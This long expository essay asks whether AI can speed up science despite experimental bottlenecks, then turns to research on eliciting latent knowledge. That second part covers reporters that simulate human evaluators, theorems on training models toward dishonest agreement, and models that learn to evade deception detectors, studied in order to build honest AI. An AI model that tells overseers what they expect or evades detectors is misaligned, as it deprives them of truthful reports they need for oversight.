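In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks what would limit science if intelligence were plentiful. He compares the problem to an air force that is short of planes, which gains little from hiring more pilots. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Some data are missing, and some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. If small errors in a forecast doubled every day, for example, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only ten days.

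Still, Amodei guesses that AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that they could make 100 years of progress in one, because scientists have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. He assumes that AI would plan experiments, direct robots and invent instruments, as well as analyse data.

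Amodei thinks hundreds of discoveries like CRISPR may be waiting for someone to make the right connections. This gene-editing tool comes from a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. They spent part of those years on experiments that showed how the system works, so CRISPR is at least as good an example of science being held back by missing experiments as by unused data.

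Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the outside world also limits how fast AI itself can improve. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra discuss agents that book travel. He thinks such an agent has to make mistakes in real organisations to learn how to avoid them. Those mistakes take time to collect, and few customers want to suffer them. In a set of slides, Narayanan writes that "learning from the internet is over" and gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates the view he shares with Sayash Kapoor, adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so self-improvement cannot remove them.

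Narayanan says it would count against his argument if skills carried over well from games to open-ended tasks, or if simulations became truly convincing. His argument is mainly about products that have to work reliably, and it is weaker for discoveries. A model that suggests ten treatments, nine of them useless, could still be very valuable if someone can test all ten.

### The case for unused data

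Protein-structure prediction is the best example of a discovery made from existing data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape can take months or years. By 2020, laboratories had deposited about 170,000 measured structures in a public collection, the Protein Data Bank, and had read the amino-acid sequences of far more proteins. DeepMind used both to train AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence.

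The sequences help because of how proteins evolve. Suppose two amino acids are far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may work only if the other becomes smaller. Across thousands of related proteins from different species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, and a program that detects this can infer that they touch. Most of the biologists who collected the sequences did so for other purposes.

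A blind test in 2020 compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error was about the width of an atom. DeepMind later released predictions for over 200 million proteins. Blekhman reports in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Hassabis has called this "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", which works out at about five years of a student's time per protein. Blekhman doubts that AI will soon make science as a whole dramatically more productive.

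AlphaFold has made it unnecessary to measure the structures of many proteins. It could do this only because biologists had spent half a century measuring other proteins, which fold according to the same physics, and recording the results in a standard form. Nobody has a comparable collection of data on what 170,000 different drugs do in the human body.

Some people go further and argue that science could advance with almost no new experiments, because the known laws of physics would fit on a postcard and any experiment beyond those that established them mainly saves computation. But predicting a result from these laws also requires a detailed description of the body or material involved, as with the toxicity of an untested compound.

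The amount of computation is another difficulty. Describing the quantum state of 300 particles, each with two possible states, can take 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) numbers, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A single caffeine molecule has 102 electrons, each with far more than two possible states. Chemists have approximations that need far less computation, but they need measurements to learn how accurate those approximations are. Amodei notes that AlphaFold did much better than decades of carefully designed physical models.

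A weaker claim is more plausible, namely that a better reasoner would need far fewer experiments than people do.

### How much reasoning can save

Suppose a scientist has 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and every experiment gives a yes or a no. Someone who tests one hypothesis at a time may need 999 experiments. The best possible reasoner designs each experiment to rule out about half of the remaining hypotheses, and so finds the true one after at most ten. No reasoner can guarantee success with nine, because nine yes-or-no results have only 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. In this example, better reasoning greatly reduces the number of experiments needed but can't eliminate the need for them.

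Existing data can further reduce the number of experiments needed. If published results already rule out all but eight hypotheses, three experiments are enough, and if they rule out all but one, the scientist needs none. A better instrument can also reduce the number, since one measurement with a thousand distinguishable outcomes could be enough on its own. Unreliable results increase it. If each result is wrong one time in ten, it provides only about 0.53 bits of information, and the scientist needs about 19 experiments instead of ten. If each is wrong four times in ten, the scientist needs more than 300.

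Ten experiments can also take a long time if each depends on the last. They take about three weeks at two days each, but two and a half years at three months each, which is not unusual for work on mice. In principle, the scientist could number the hypotheses in binary and run all ten experiments at once, each testing one digit of the true hypothesis's number. But scientists can rarely design an experiment that separates any chosen 500 hypotheses from the other 500.

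Another calculation treats research as a product of thinking, C, and experiments, E, both of which equal 1 today:

output = 2 / (1/C + 1/E)

Today's output is then 2/(1 + 1) = 1. If thinking increases a thousandfold and experiments stay the same, output rises to 2/(0.001 + 1), or just under 2. After that, output depends almost entirely on experiments, and doubling them almost doubles it again.

This result depends on the formula's assumption that thinking is a poor substitute for experiments. If the formula were √(C × E), the same thousandfold increase in thinking would multiply output by about 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that thinking can probably replace computing power in AI research more easily than economists' estimates from other fields suggest. The formula also counts all experiments equally, although a good reasoner might choose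 more informative ones.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, makes a simpler estimate for each field. He suggests that perhaps 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics is intelligence and routine mental work. If AI made that part instantaneous, the remaining 10% would take as long as before, so mathematics would go about ten times faster. In a science where thinking took up half the time, the same change would only double the speed. Duraisamy concedes that the proportions may change as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, question the common assumption that science will speed up greatly once AI helps at every stage.

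### Machine-learning research

Machine learning experiments usually involve training a model, and they are limited by computing power. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers how quickly the field would advance with much more capable AI. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much choosing experiments well can relieve this constraint. It used eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting pretraining data and modelling human preferences. The model being tested proposed one experiment at a time and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiment. Each run could use a single specialised chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding model and budget, and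 the best expert attempt at each task served as the standard.

The main measure is how much experimental computing the model and the expert each need to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours of experiments to match an expert's 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

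Opus 5.5 therefore needed fewer experiments, but they still took many hours. To do without experiments, a model would have to predict their results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by showing models the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in a run and asking them to predict the score of another. Across 1,173 experiments, recent models closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by about October 2030.

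The researchers also tried replacing experiments with thought. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model became 1.38 times as efficient at 53% greater cost, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no real improvement. The extra thinking did change its behaviour, as it often wrote down the number it expected before an experiment finished and listed conditions for stopping early.

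The strongest experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was more than chance. They first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment, so it could more easily mistake luck for progress.

TasteVal also gives some evidence that unused data matters. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. None contained a component missing from the published literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. The experts combined published methods without changing them in 72% of their solutions. Models apparently caught up with people on these tasks by choosing, combining and tuning known methods, and by running experiments to see which combinations worked.

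The tasks were convenient because the models could see a reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect. The researchers had also chosen the problems, whereas *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether models can choose what to work on. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from literature up to 2025, and the study compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The comparison measures agreement with researchers more than merit, since a proposal that nobody followed up could still be good.

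### Chemistry and biology laboratories

Experiments on cells and molecules are harder to speed up than experiments on a chip. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts them with mathematics, where a program can check thousands of candidate solutions at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. Zitnik writes that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that the evidence that such systems can test a hypothesis and use the result to improve it is still often anecdotal.

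Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built one such system by adding language models and automated reasoning to a laboratory robot called Eve. The system looks for open questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that it has made new discoveries with little human help. Yeast suits this work because it is cheap and grows quickly, so a program can complete many rounds of experiments in the time one round takes with mice.

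An October 2026 report by 张 in *Science and Technology Daily* describes a Google system that designs molecules, plans tests on a liquid-handling robot and uses the results to revise its next designs. Before sending instructions to the robot, the system checks them against a digital copy of the workbench, which records the position of the robot arm and how much liquid is in each well. This catches errors such as a collision or an attempt to draw liquid from an empty well. One search for molecules that recognise the protein myoglobin produced an apparent improvement, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognise the target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

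Even a system that interprets its own results needs further experiments to find out when it has misread them. People still review its designs and supervise the robot, and Google calls it a research prototype.

Faster experiments don't remove the problem of interpreting data reliably. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of 58 materials proposed by computer calculations. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had not discovered any new materials, because its automated analysis had misidentified many of the products.

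Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that automated laboratories now work day and night on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. Running a laboratory 168 hours a week instead of 40 gives about four times as many hours of work, but it doesn't speed up a culture that needs a week to grow.

When a system succeeds in a real laboratory, it is hard to tell whether it learned from its experiments or from something it had read. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built a test that separates the two. Its program, Albert, uses virtual instruments to explore simulated worlds whose invented laws differ from ours, so remembering a textbook will not help. Albert has to form hypotheses and run experiments until it judges that it has found all the laws. In real chemistry and biology, a model can use the literature to rule out many hypotheses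 before it starts. It will then need fewer experiments, but it will still need some, except in special cases such as protein shapes.

### Clinical trials

New drugs are delayed because they must be tested on people before doctors can use them. Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the delay, but thinks much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work. Suppose half of patients recover without treatment, and a drug raises this to 55%. A trial needs about 1,600 patients in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the drug raised recovery to 90%, about 20 patients in each group would be enough.

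Better reasoning in the laboratory could therefore make trials much smaller by supplying better drugs, and could avoid many trials by rejecting bad candidates earlier. Detecting rare side effects would still take large trials. If a drug causes a serious side effect in one patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 people taking it for a 95% chance of including even one case, however well the drug works.

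Designing a vaccine can take a small fraction of the time needed to develop it. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise it until December. The main trial enrolled about 30,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. Researchers then had to wait for some participants to catch the disease in everyday life, and a better vaccine designer could not have shortened that wait. In the main analysis, 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill, compared with 11 in the vaccine group.

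Amodei argues that regulators could have approved such vaccines in about two months. He also hopes that better cell and animal models, or simulations, will reduce the number of trials. Drugs against ageing would benefit most, because their effects take decades to appear. But researchers would first need human data to show that the models or simulations predict what happens in people. Of the fields discussed here, clinical medicine best fits the view that science is held back by missing experiments.

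### Fundamental physics

In particle physics, a shortage of data can make extra intelligence almost useless. Amodei points out that physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Working out what an existing theory implies, by contrast, takes no new experiments, much as with the mathematical proofs. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, by cpwalker, describes a case from February 2026, when physicists at several universities and the Institute for Advanced Study reported that GPT-5.2 had spotted a pattern in gluon scattering amplitudes. Gluons carry the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and physicists use the amplitudes to calculate the probability that colliding gluons will scatter in a particular way.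 People had studied these amplitudes for 40 years. The theory already determined the pattern, but such calculations cannot show whether nature follows some deeper theory.

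## Why a model that knows the answer may still not report it

Suppose the first view is right, and pretraining has taught a model something no person knows. Its supervisors still have to get the model to report it. Asking may not work because, as Millidge pointed out, a model that predicts human writing tends to write what a person would. The obvious next step is to train the model to tell the truth by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones.

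Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains how training a model to tell the truth can teach it something else. When someone asks what happens if you break a mirror, a language model may reply that you get seven years of bad luck. Trainers could mark that answer wrong and reward the reply that this is just a superstition, then do the same for stepping on cracks in the pavement. The model might learn to tell the truth, or it might learn to call everything a superstition, including the danger of sticking a fork in an electrical socket. The trainers could find that mistake by asking about the socket, and then correct it. But if the model learned to say whatever its trainers believe, they could not find the mistake by asking questions whose answers they are sure of, because the model would give the answers they expect.

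### The diamond and the camera

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report that set out the problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, takes recent camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video people would like, usually one showing the diamond still on its pedestal.

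Some actions would produce a good video but a bad outcome. For example, a thief might take the diamond after putting a screen in front of the camera that shows the untouched room. A search that judges plans by the video would rate a plan that allowed this as highly as one that caught the thief. More cameras would help for a while, but the search could then find plans that fool those too, and the owners would have to keep adding more.

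But the predictor has to take the screen into account to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, so the information the owners want is already in the system. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train the reporter on cases simple enough that they can be sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

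### Two reporters with the same score

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts that into words. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. Asking both whether the diamond is still in the vault would give these results:

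| What happens | People's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief uses a screen with visible edges | No | No | No |
| A thief uses a perfect screen | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only the first three cases, people label every case correctly and both reporters get perfect scores. If the data also include the fourth case, people label it wrongly, so the simulator scores higher.

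One way to break the tie is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the video shows. A person could run the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then label what really happened. If the operator exploits a weakness in the camera's software that the observers don't think of, a reporter that simulates those observers will give the wrong answer and lose marks. *Split Personality Training* (2026) applies the same principle to language models. Its labels come from a model that has access to the hidden instructions behind each response, which a reviewer who saw only the response would not have.

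But a reporter could simulate a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. The reporter's answers would match the operator's labels, but it would still miss an attack that depends on physics no human understands. AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this can always keep up with what the predictor learns. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may be much easier to train than one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If so, even the best-informed people would lack some of the knowledge the predictor uses.

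### Concepts that do not match

A direct translator must also convert the model's concepts into ours. This is easy if the predictor represents which object is at each position in the vault. But it might represent only atoms, and the translator would then have to work out which arrangements of about 10²² atoms count as a one-carat diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology mismatch. They worry most about models whose concepts are different in kind from ours, rather than just more detailed or more general.

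A mismatch between the model's concepts and human ones makes the direct translator's task harder. It barely affects the human simulator, which needs only the predicted video, the actions and a model of how people think. Training may therefore become more likely to produce a simulator as the model's concepts grow less like ours.

Sometimes the human concept is faulty. Suppose people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, and they ask a model that knows about viruses whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. Christiano and colleagues think the model should say yes if the guests infected one another, because "miasma" is the only word these people have for whatever makes illness spread. If somebody had poisoned the guests, it should say no. The researchers concentrate on questions that people understand and that have clear answers, and don't regard borderline cases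 like this one as a fair test of a method.

They call this narrow elicitation and argue that it may be enough to keep people safe. But it would not get every superhuman answer out of a model. With a narrow solution, doctors could learn whether patients will survive a new treatment, but they wouldn't necessarily learn how the treatment works if people lack the concepts to understand it.

### Honesty and truthfulness

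Friedl and colleagues prove that a problem remains even without concept mismatch. They use a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which facts, decisions and rewards depend on which others. The people who train a model cannot make its reward depend directly on facts that are latent for them, meaning facts they don't observe directly.

In one of their examples, a model judges whether pieces of code are correct. Let Y be whether the code really is correct, D the model's answer, and E the verdict of the human engineer who evaluates it. The answer is truthful if

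D = Y

and honest if D is the value of y that maximises

P_A(Y = y | o)

where P_A stands for the model's own beliefs and o for what it observes. In other words, an honest model gives its best guess. It counts as honest even if it is only 60% sure and doesn't mention its doubts.

An honest report can be false for two reasons. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes honestly make a wrong call because he lacks information. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they took bribes, so he ignores them and can honestly make a wrong call because of that false belief.

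Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable model whose observations determine the answer, because its best guesses are then always right. Even a less capable model maximizes its expected reward by giving its best guess, provided that the reward depends on the truth. But in the code example the reward depends on E, so the model earns it by agreeing with the engineer.

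### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Random mistakes do little harm. If the engineer misjudges a random 5% of programs, an honest model that is always right still earns the reward 95% of the time, and no other way of answering earns it more often.

Suppose instead that the engineer usually overlooks a certain timing bug and approves 90% of the programs that contain it. A model that recognises the bug is rewarded 10% of the time if it reports the bug and 90% of the time if it calls the program correct. Because the model can learn to predict the engineer's mistakes, its best guess about the engineer's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about whether the program is correct.

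The first of the two main theorems is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable model is a simulator of the evaluator. A fully capable model is one that always gives the answer that earns the most reward on average. The proof works like the example. When the model's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict, it has to answer with its guess about the verdict, or it would lose reward and not be fully capable. Its capability also ensures that it knows the truth, so it gives an answer it does not believe.

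Real models fall short of this ideal, which may help their supervisors. It did help in the weak-to-strong experiments, where students were more accurate than the flawed labels they were trained on.

### When the evaluator makes none

The second theorem is about perfect feedback. Suppose the engineer judges every program in the training data correctly, perhaps because the programs are all short. A model trained on those judgments could learn to report whether code is correct, or to report what the engineer would conclude. Both rules give the same answer to every training question, so both earn the highest possible reward. Their answers differ only on new programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

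If training may produce any model that does perfectly on the training data, it may produce the simulator. The theorem requires only that the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside the training data, as every human evaluator would. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training strategy that gives feedback only on a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model.

This result doesn't show that a simulator is likely. A similar argument would show that no set of sums is certain to teach a model addition, since the model might learn a rule that changes for numbers larger than any in the training data. Few people would worry about that, because such a rule would be oddly arbitrary. A simulator is more plausible because saying what people would believe is a less arbitrary rule, and a model that has learned to predict human writing has already been trained extensively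 to do it.

### What the theorems assume

The second theorem assumes that training doesn't favor any one model over others that do equally well on the training data. Real training methods produce some rules more easily than others. But nobody knows whether they produce honest reporting more easily than simulation, so the assumption fairly describes what developers can currently rely on.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its evaluators describe the world with the same set of variables. This assumption excludes concept mismatch, which would probably make honesty harder to achieve and to define. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in one's own picture of the world.

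A third assumption, that everyone already makes full use of what they know, matters more for superhuman answers. It is standard in formal models of knowledge. Friedl and colleagues mention that a model might know more than a person because it is better at mathematics or has more computing power, but they leave this possibility out. Their theorems therefore cover what a model already knows, but not answers it could work out but hasn't yet. The code example fits this assumption poorly. A program's text and a description of what it should do usually settle whether it is correct, so an engineer who made full use of both would not miss any bugs.

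The theorem about learnable mistakes holds for almost all diagrams in which the best answer depends on the circumstances and affects nothing except the reward. These conditions are a better fit for a model that only answers questions than for one that also operates a vault.

### Favouring the honest reporter

Since the second theorem depends on indifference, developers could try to make training favour the direct translator, for example by penalising complexity. A translator only has to look up what the predictor has already worked out, whereas a simulator needs a model of human reasoning. But Christiano and colleagues argue that a larger predictor may be harder to translate, while the difficulty of simulating a human stays the same. For a large enough predictor, the penalty would then favour the simulator. This might happen at a smaller size in a language model, because pretraining has already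 supplied a detailed model of what people believe, which a simulator could use.

Penalising slow reporters has a similar weakness but looks more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's computation while the simulator has to do at least some of its own. The penalty would help only if the training questions were hard enough for this saving to matter, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone can construct such questions.

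A third idea is to penalise a reporter that still gives plausible answers when developers connect it to a different predictor. You could catch a fake Chinese interpreter in a similar way, by playing them a recording in Japanese and seeing whether they translate it just as fluently. But a simulator could learn to recognise its usual predictor and produce nonsense with any other.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for further ideas, which drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. One proposal, described in *ELK prize results*, uses a series of thefts in which the thief puts up the screen a little faster each time. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody watching can see it happen. Hardly anything has changed in the vault since the ninth attempt, but a simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise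 such jumps. However, an honest translator's answers might also jump, because the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the predictor's state but changes its meaning a lot.

Many of these objections are deliberately far-fetched. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, because they want one that still works for systems far more capable than people. A method that fails this test might still work well in practice. In 2021 Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that there is a method that passes this test.

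### Training on internal states

The theorems are about feedback on behaviour, so they don't rule out feedback on what happens inside a model. Developers could build a detector that recognises deception from a model's internal activity, and penalise the model whenever the detector flags deception. The main objection is that the model may learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that either can happen, depending on how large the penalty is and how strongly training discourages the model from changing. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that the less reliable the detector, the more the trained model deceives.

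Access to internal activity does not by itself remove the original ambiguity either. The reporter in the vault can read everything in the predictor and may still be a simulator. Similarly, if people build a detector from questions they can check, it might respond to what is true or to what people would think is true, and they cannot use those questions to tell which.

### Changing what the model learns to predict

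Other researchers want training itself to separate truth from human opinion. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model, throughout training, how good the oversight of each answer is. After training, users would ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. But training would include no ideal evaluator, so the model would have to extrapolate from worse ones, and it might instead give the answer that a very careful human would approve.

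*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting the training data. If an author wrote that a drug is safe, the data would record only that the author wrote it. The model would treat "the drug is safe" as a separate statement and estimate its probability from how well it helps to explain everything in the data. Only things like direct measurements, program outputs and proofs would count as established facts. Users could then ask whether the drug is safe, rather than what people say about it.

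This design would remove the reward for agreeing with an evaluator. It depends on the separate statement coming to mean that the drug is safe rather than that people believe it is safe, since either would explain the author's words. Bengio and colleagues expect the statement to take the first meaning because a single fact can explain many kinds of evidence, including measurements, but they treat this as an assumption that needs testing. They have not yet built the system that would rewrite the data. They also acknowledge that the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since a model could have beliefs it cannot put into words.

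## Experiments in drawing out knowledge the supervisor lacks

The impossibility theorems show that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, but a method without a guarantee may still work most of the time. Researchers usually test such methods on questions much like ones the model has already read. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this by using photographs, which a network can learn from without seeing any words.

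The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. It was right 56.6% of the time. The students were two DINO models, which had learned from photographs without labels and so had not been taught what anything is called. DINO training crops and recolours each photograph in various ways and adjusts the network until it produces similar outputs for all the versions.

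AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs, mistakes included. The researchers left the DINO models as they were and trained a linear probe, which can only add up a model's internal signals with different weights, to predict AlexNet's labels. They then tested the probes on 10,000 other photographs:

| DINO model | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
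| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students outperformed their supervisor. The more capable student gained more (7.6 points versus 4.1), but it recovered a smaller share of its performance gap (PGR) because it had a larger gap to close.

AlexNet correctly labelled roughly 23 of the 40 or so photographs in each category. As long as the wrong labels are spread over many categories, the right one is still the most common. A network that already responds similarly to all photographs of teapots then only has to learn which name goes with that response.

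### What the choice of photographs gives away

Burns and colleagues say this experiment is free of pretraining leakage, since the DINO models had never seen a label. It shows that flawed labels can draw out categories that nobody named during pretraining. But these were categories people already recognise, such as teapots. AlexNet, the supervisor, had learned them from human labels, so it had the right categories and only applied them badly. On a superhuman task, the useful category might be one that nobody has noticed.

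The choice of photographs may also have provided information about the categories. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that training without labels can still involve human supervision, because people decide what is worth photographing and put it in the middle of the frame. The makers of ImageNet collected pictures to fit a list of categories, and the original DINO models trained on those same pictures with the labels removed. Lao reports that DINO-family models did better on ImageNet when their training data included more pictures centred on one object, and worse when it included more generic pictures.

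The training rule can also contain human judgement. Lao gives the example of treating a picture and its mirror image as the same thing, which is sensible for most objects but wrong for road signs. Some useful structure does come from the world, such as the way objects move separately. But nobody could choose pictures to bring out a kind of cell that biologists have not yet distinguished, and microscope images often have no main object.

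The student was less likely to copy its supervisor's mistakes in the photograph experiment than it would be with human supervisors. Training gave the DINO models no information about AlexNet's mistakes, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people believe. Burns and colleagues tested what happens when a student can easily predict its supervisor by adding the weak supervisor's answer to each of their language questions. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the extra training term that rewards confidence, it fell from about 80% to under 5%.

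### Looking for answers that agree with each other

If human labels are the problem, one could try to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". A probe reads the model's internal activity and assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Before that, the researchers subtract the average activity for each kind of ending, so that the probe doesn't simply detect the word "Yes". They then adjust the probe to reduce

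[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct answers. When prompts began with wrongly answered questions, one model imitated the mistakes, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model didn't fall, so the model still represented the right answers.

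The penalty is also zero if the probe gets every answer backwards, so the researchers scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one. That takes only one bit of outside help. A worse problem is that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). For example, a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for those with an odd number, has a penalty of zero and no connection with truth.

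Such probes exist in theory, but training might never find them. To check, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes had been good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, but with the added words they did no better than chance, and many had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed". When the prompt included the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's. This is the human simulator problem again, since a character's beliefs can be just as consistent as the facts. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same trouble telling the two apart.

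### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses a stronger kind of consistency, which it calls internal coherence. The method looks for a set of labels in which the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. The score to maximise is

α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where yᵢ is the label on example xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two parts. Consider these claims:

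1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

Avoiding contradictions means marking one of the first two claims true and one of the last two, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Marking claims 2 and 4 true fits the model's concept of harmlessness, so each label in that set makes the others easier to predict.

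With thousands of examples, there are too many combinations of labels to try them all, so the search starts from a few random labels, usually eight. It then picks one example at a time, gives it the model's most likely label, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally ones that lower it, which helps it escape from a bad start. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

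| Task | Coherent labels | Correct labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Guessing an author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

The task in the last row comes closest to being superhuman. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. Five human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so the method drew out an ability that these potential supervisors lacked. But the researchers could score the answers because the bloggers had stated their gender. Many other people also mention their gender in posts on the web, so pretraining may have taught this task fairly directly.

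The researchers also used the method to train a chat assistant from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, but it was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. The judge was another Anthropic model.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests why coherence helps. Many rules can fit the same examples, and favouring answers to which the pretrained model assigns a high probability together guards against picking an arbitrary rule. This should work well where human writing is a good guide to the truth, but where people share a mistake, the wrong answers may be more coherent.

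### When the concept is not an obvious one

The coherence method has a clear limit, which its developers demonstrated with pairs of poems. They defined the better poem as the one containing the word "sun", but told the model only to judge which was better. The method did no better than guessing. The model could surely detect the word, but nothing in the question connected it with quality. A supervisor could have conveyed the rule with a few labelled examples. On a superhuman task, the right concept might be just as far from anything the question brings to mind, and nobody could supply the examples.

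*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested unsupervised elicitation methods on political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. These included a relative of the coherence method that takes less compute. The study tested no methods that fine-tune the model, so the full coherence method might have done better.

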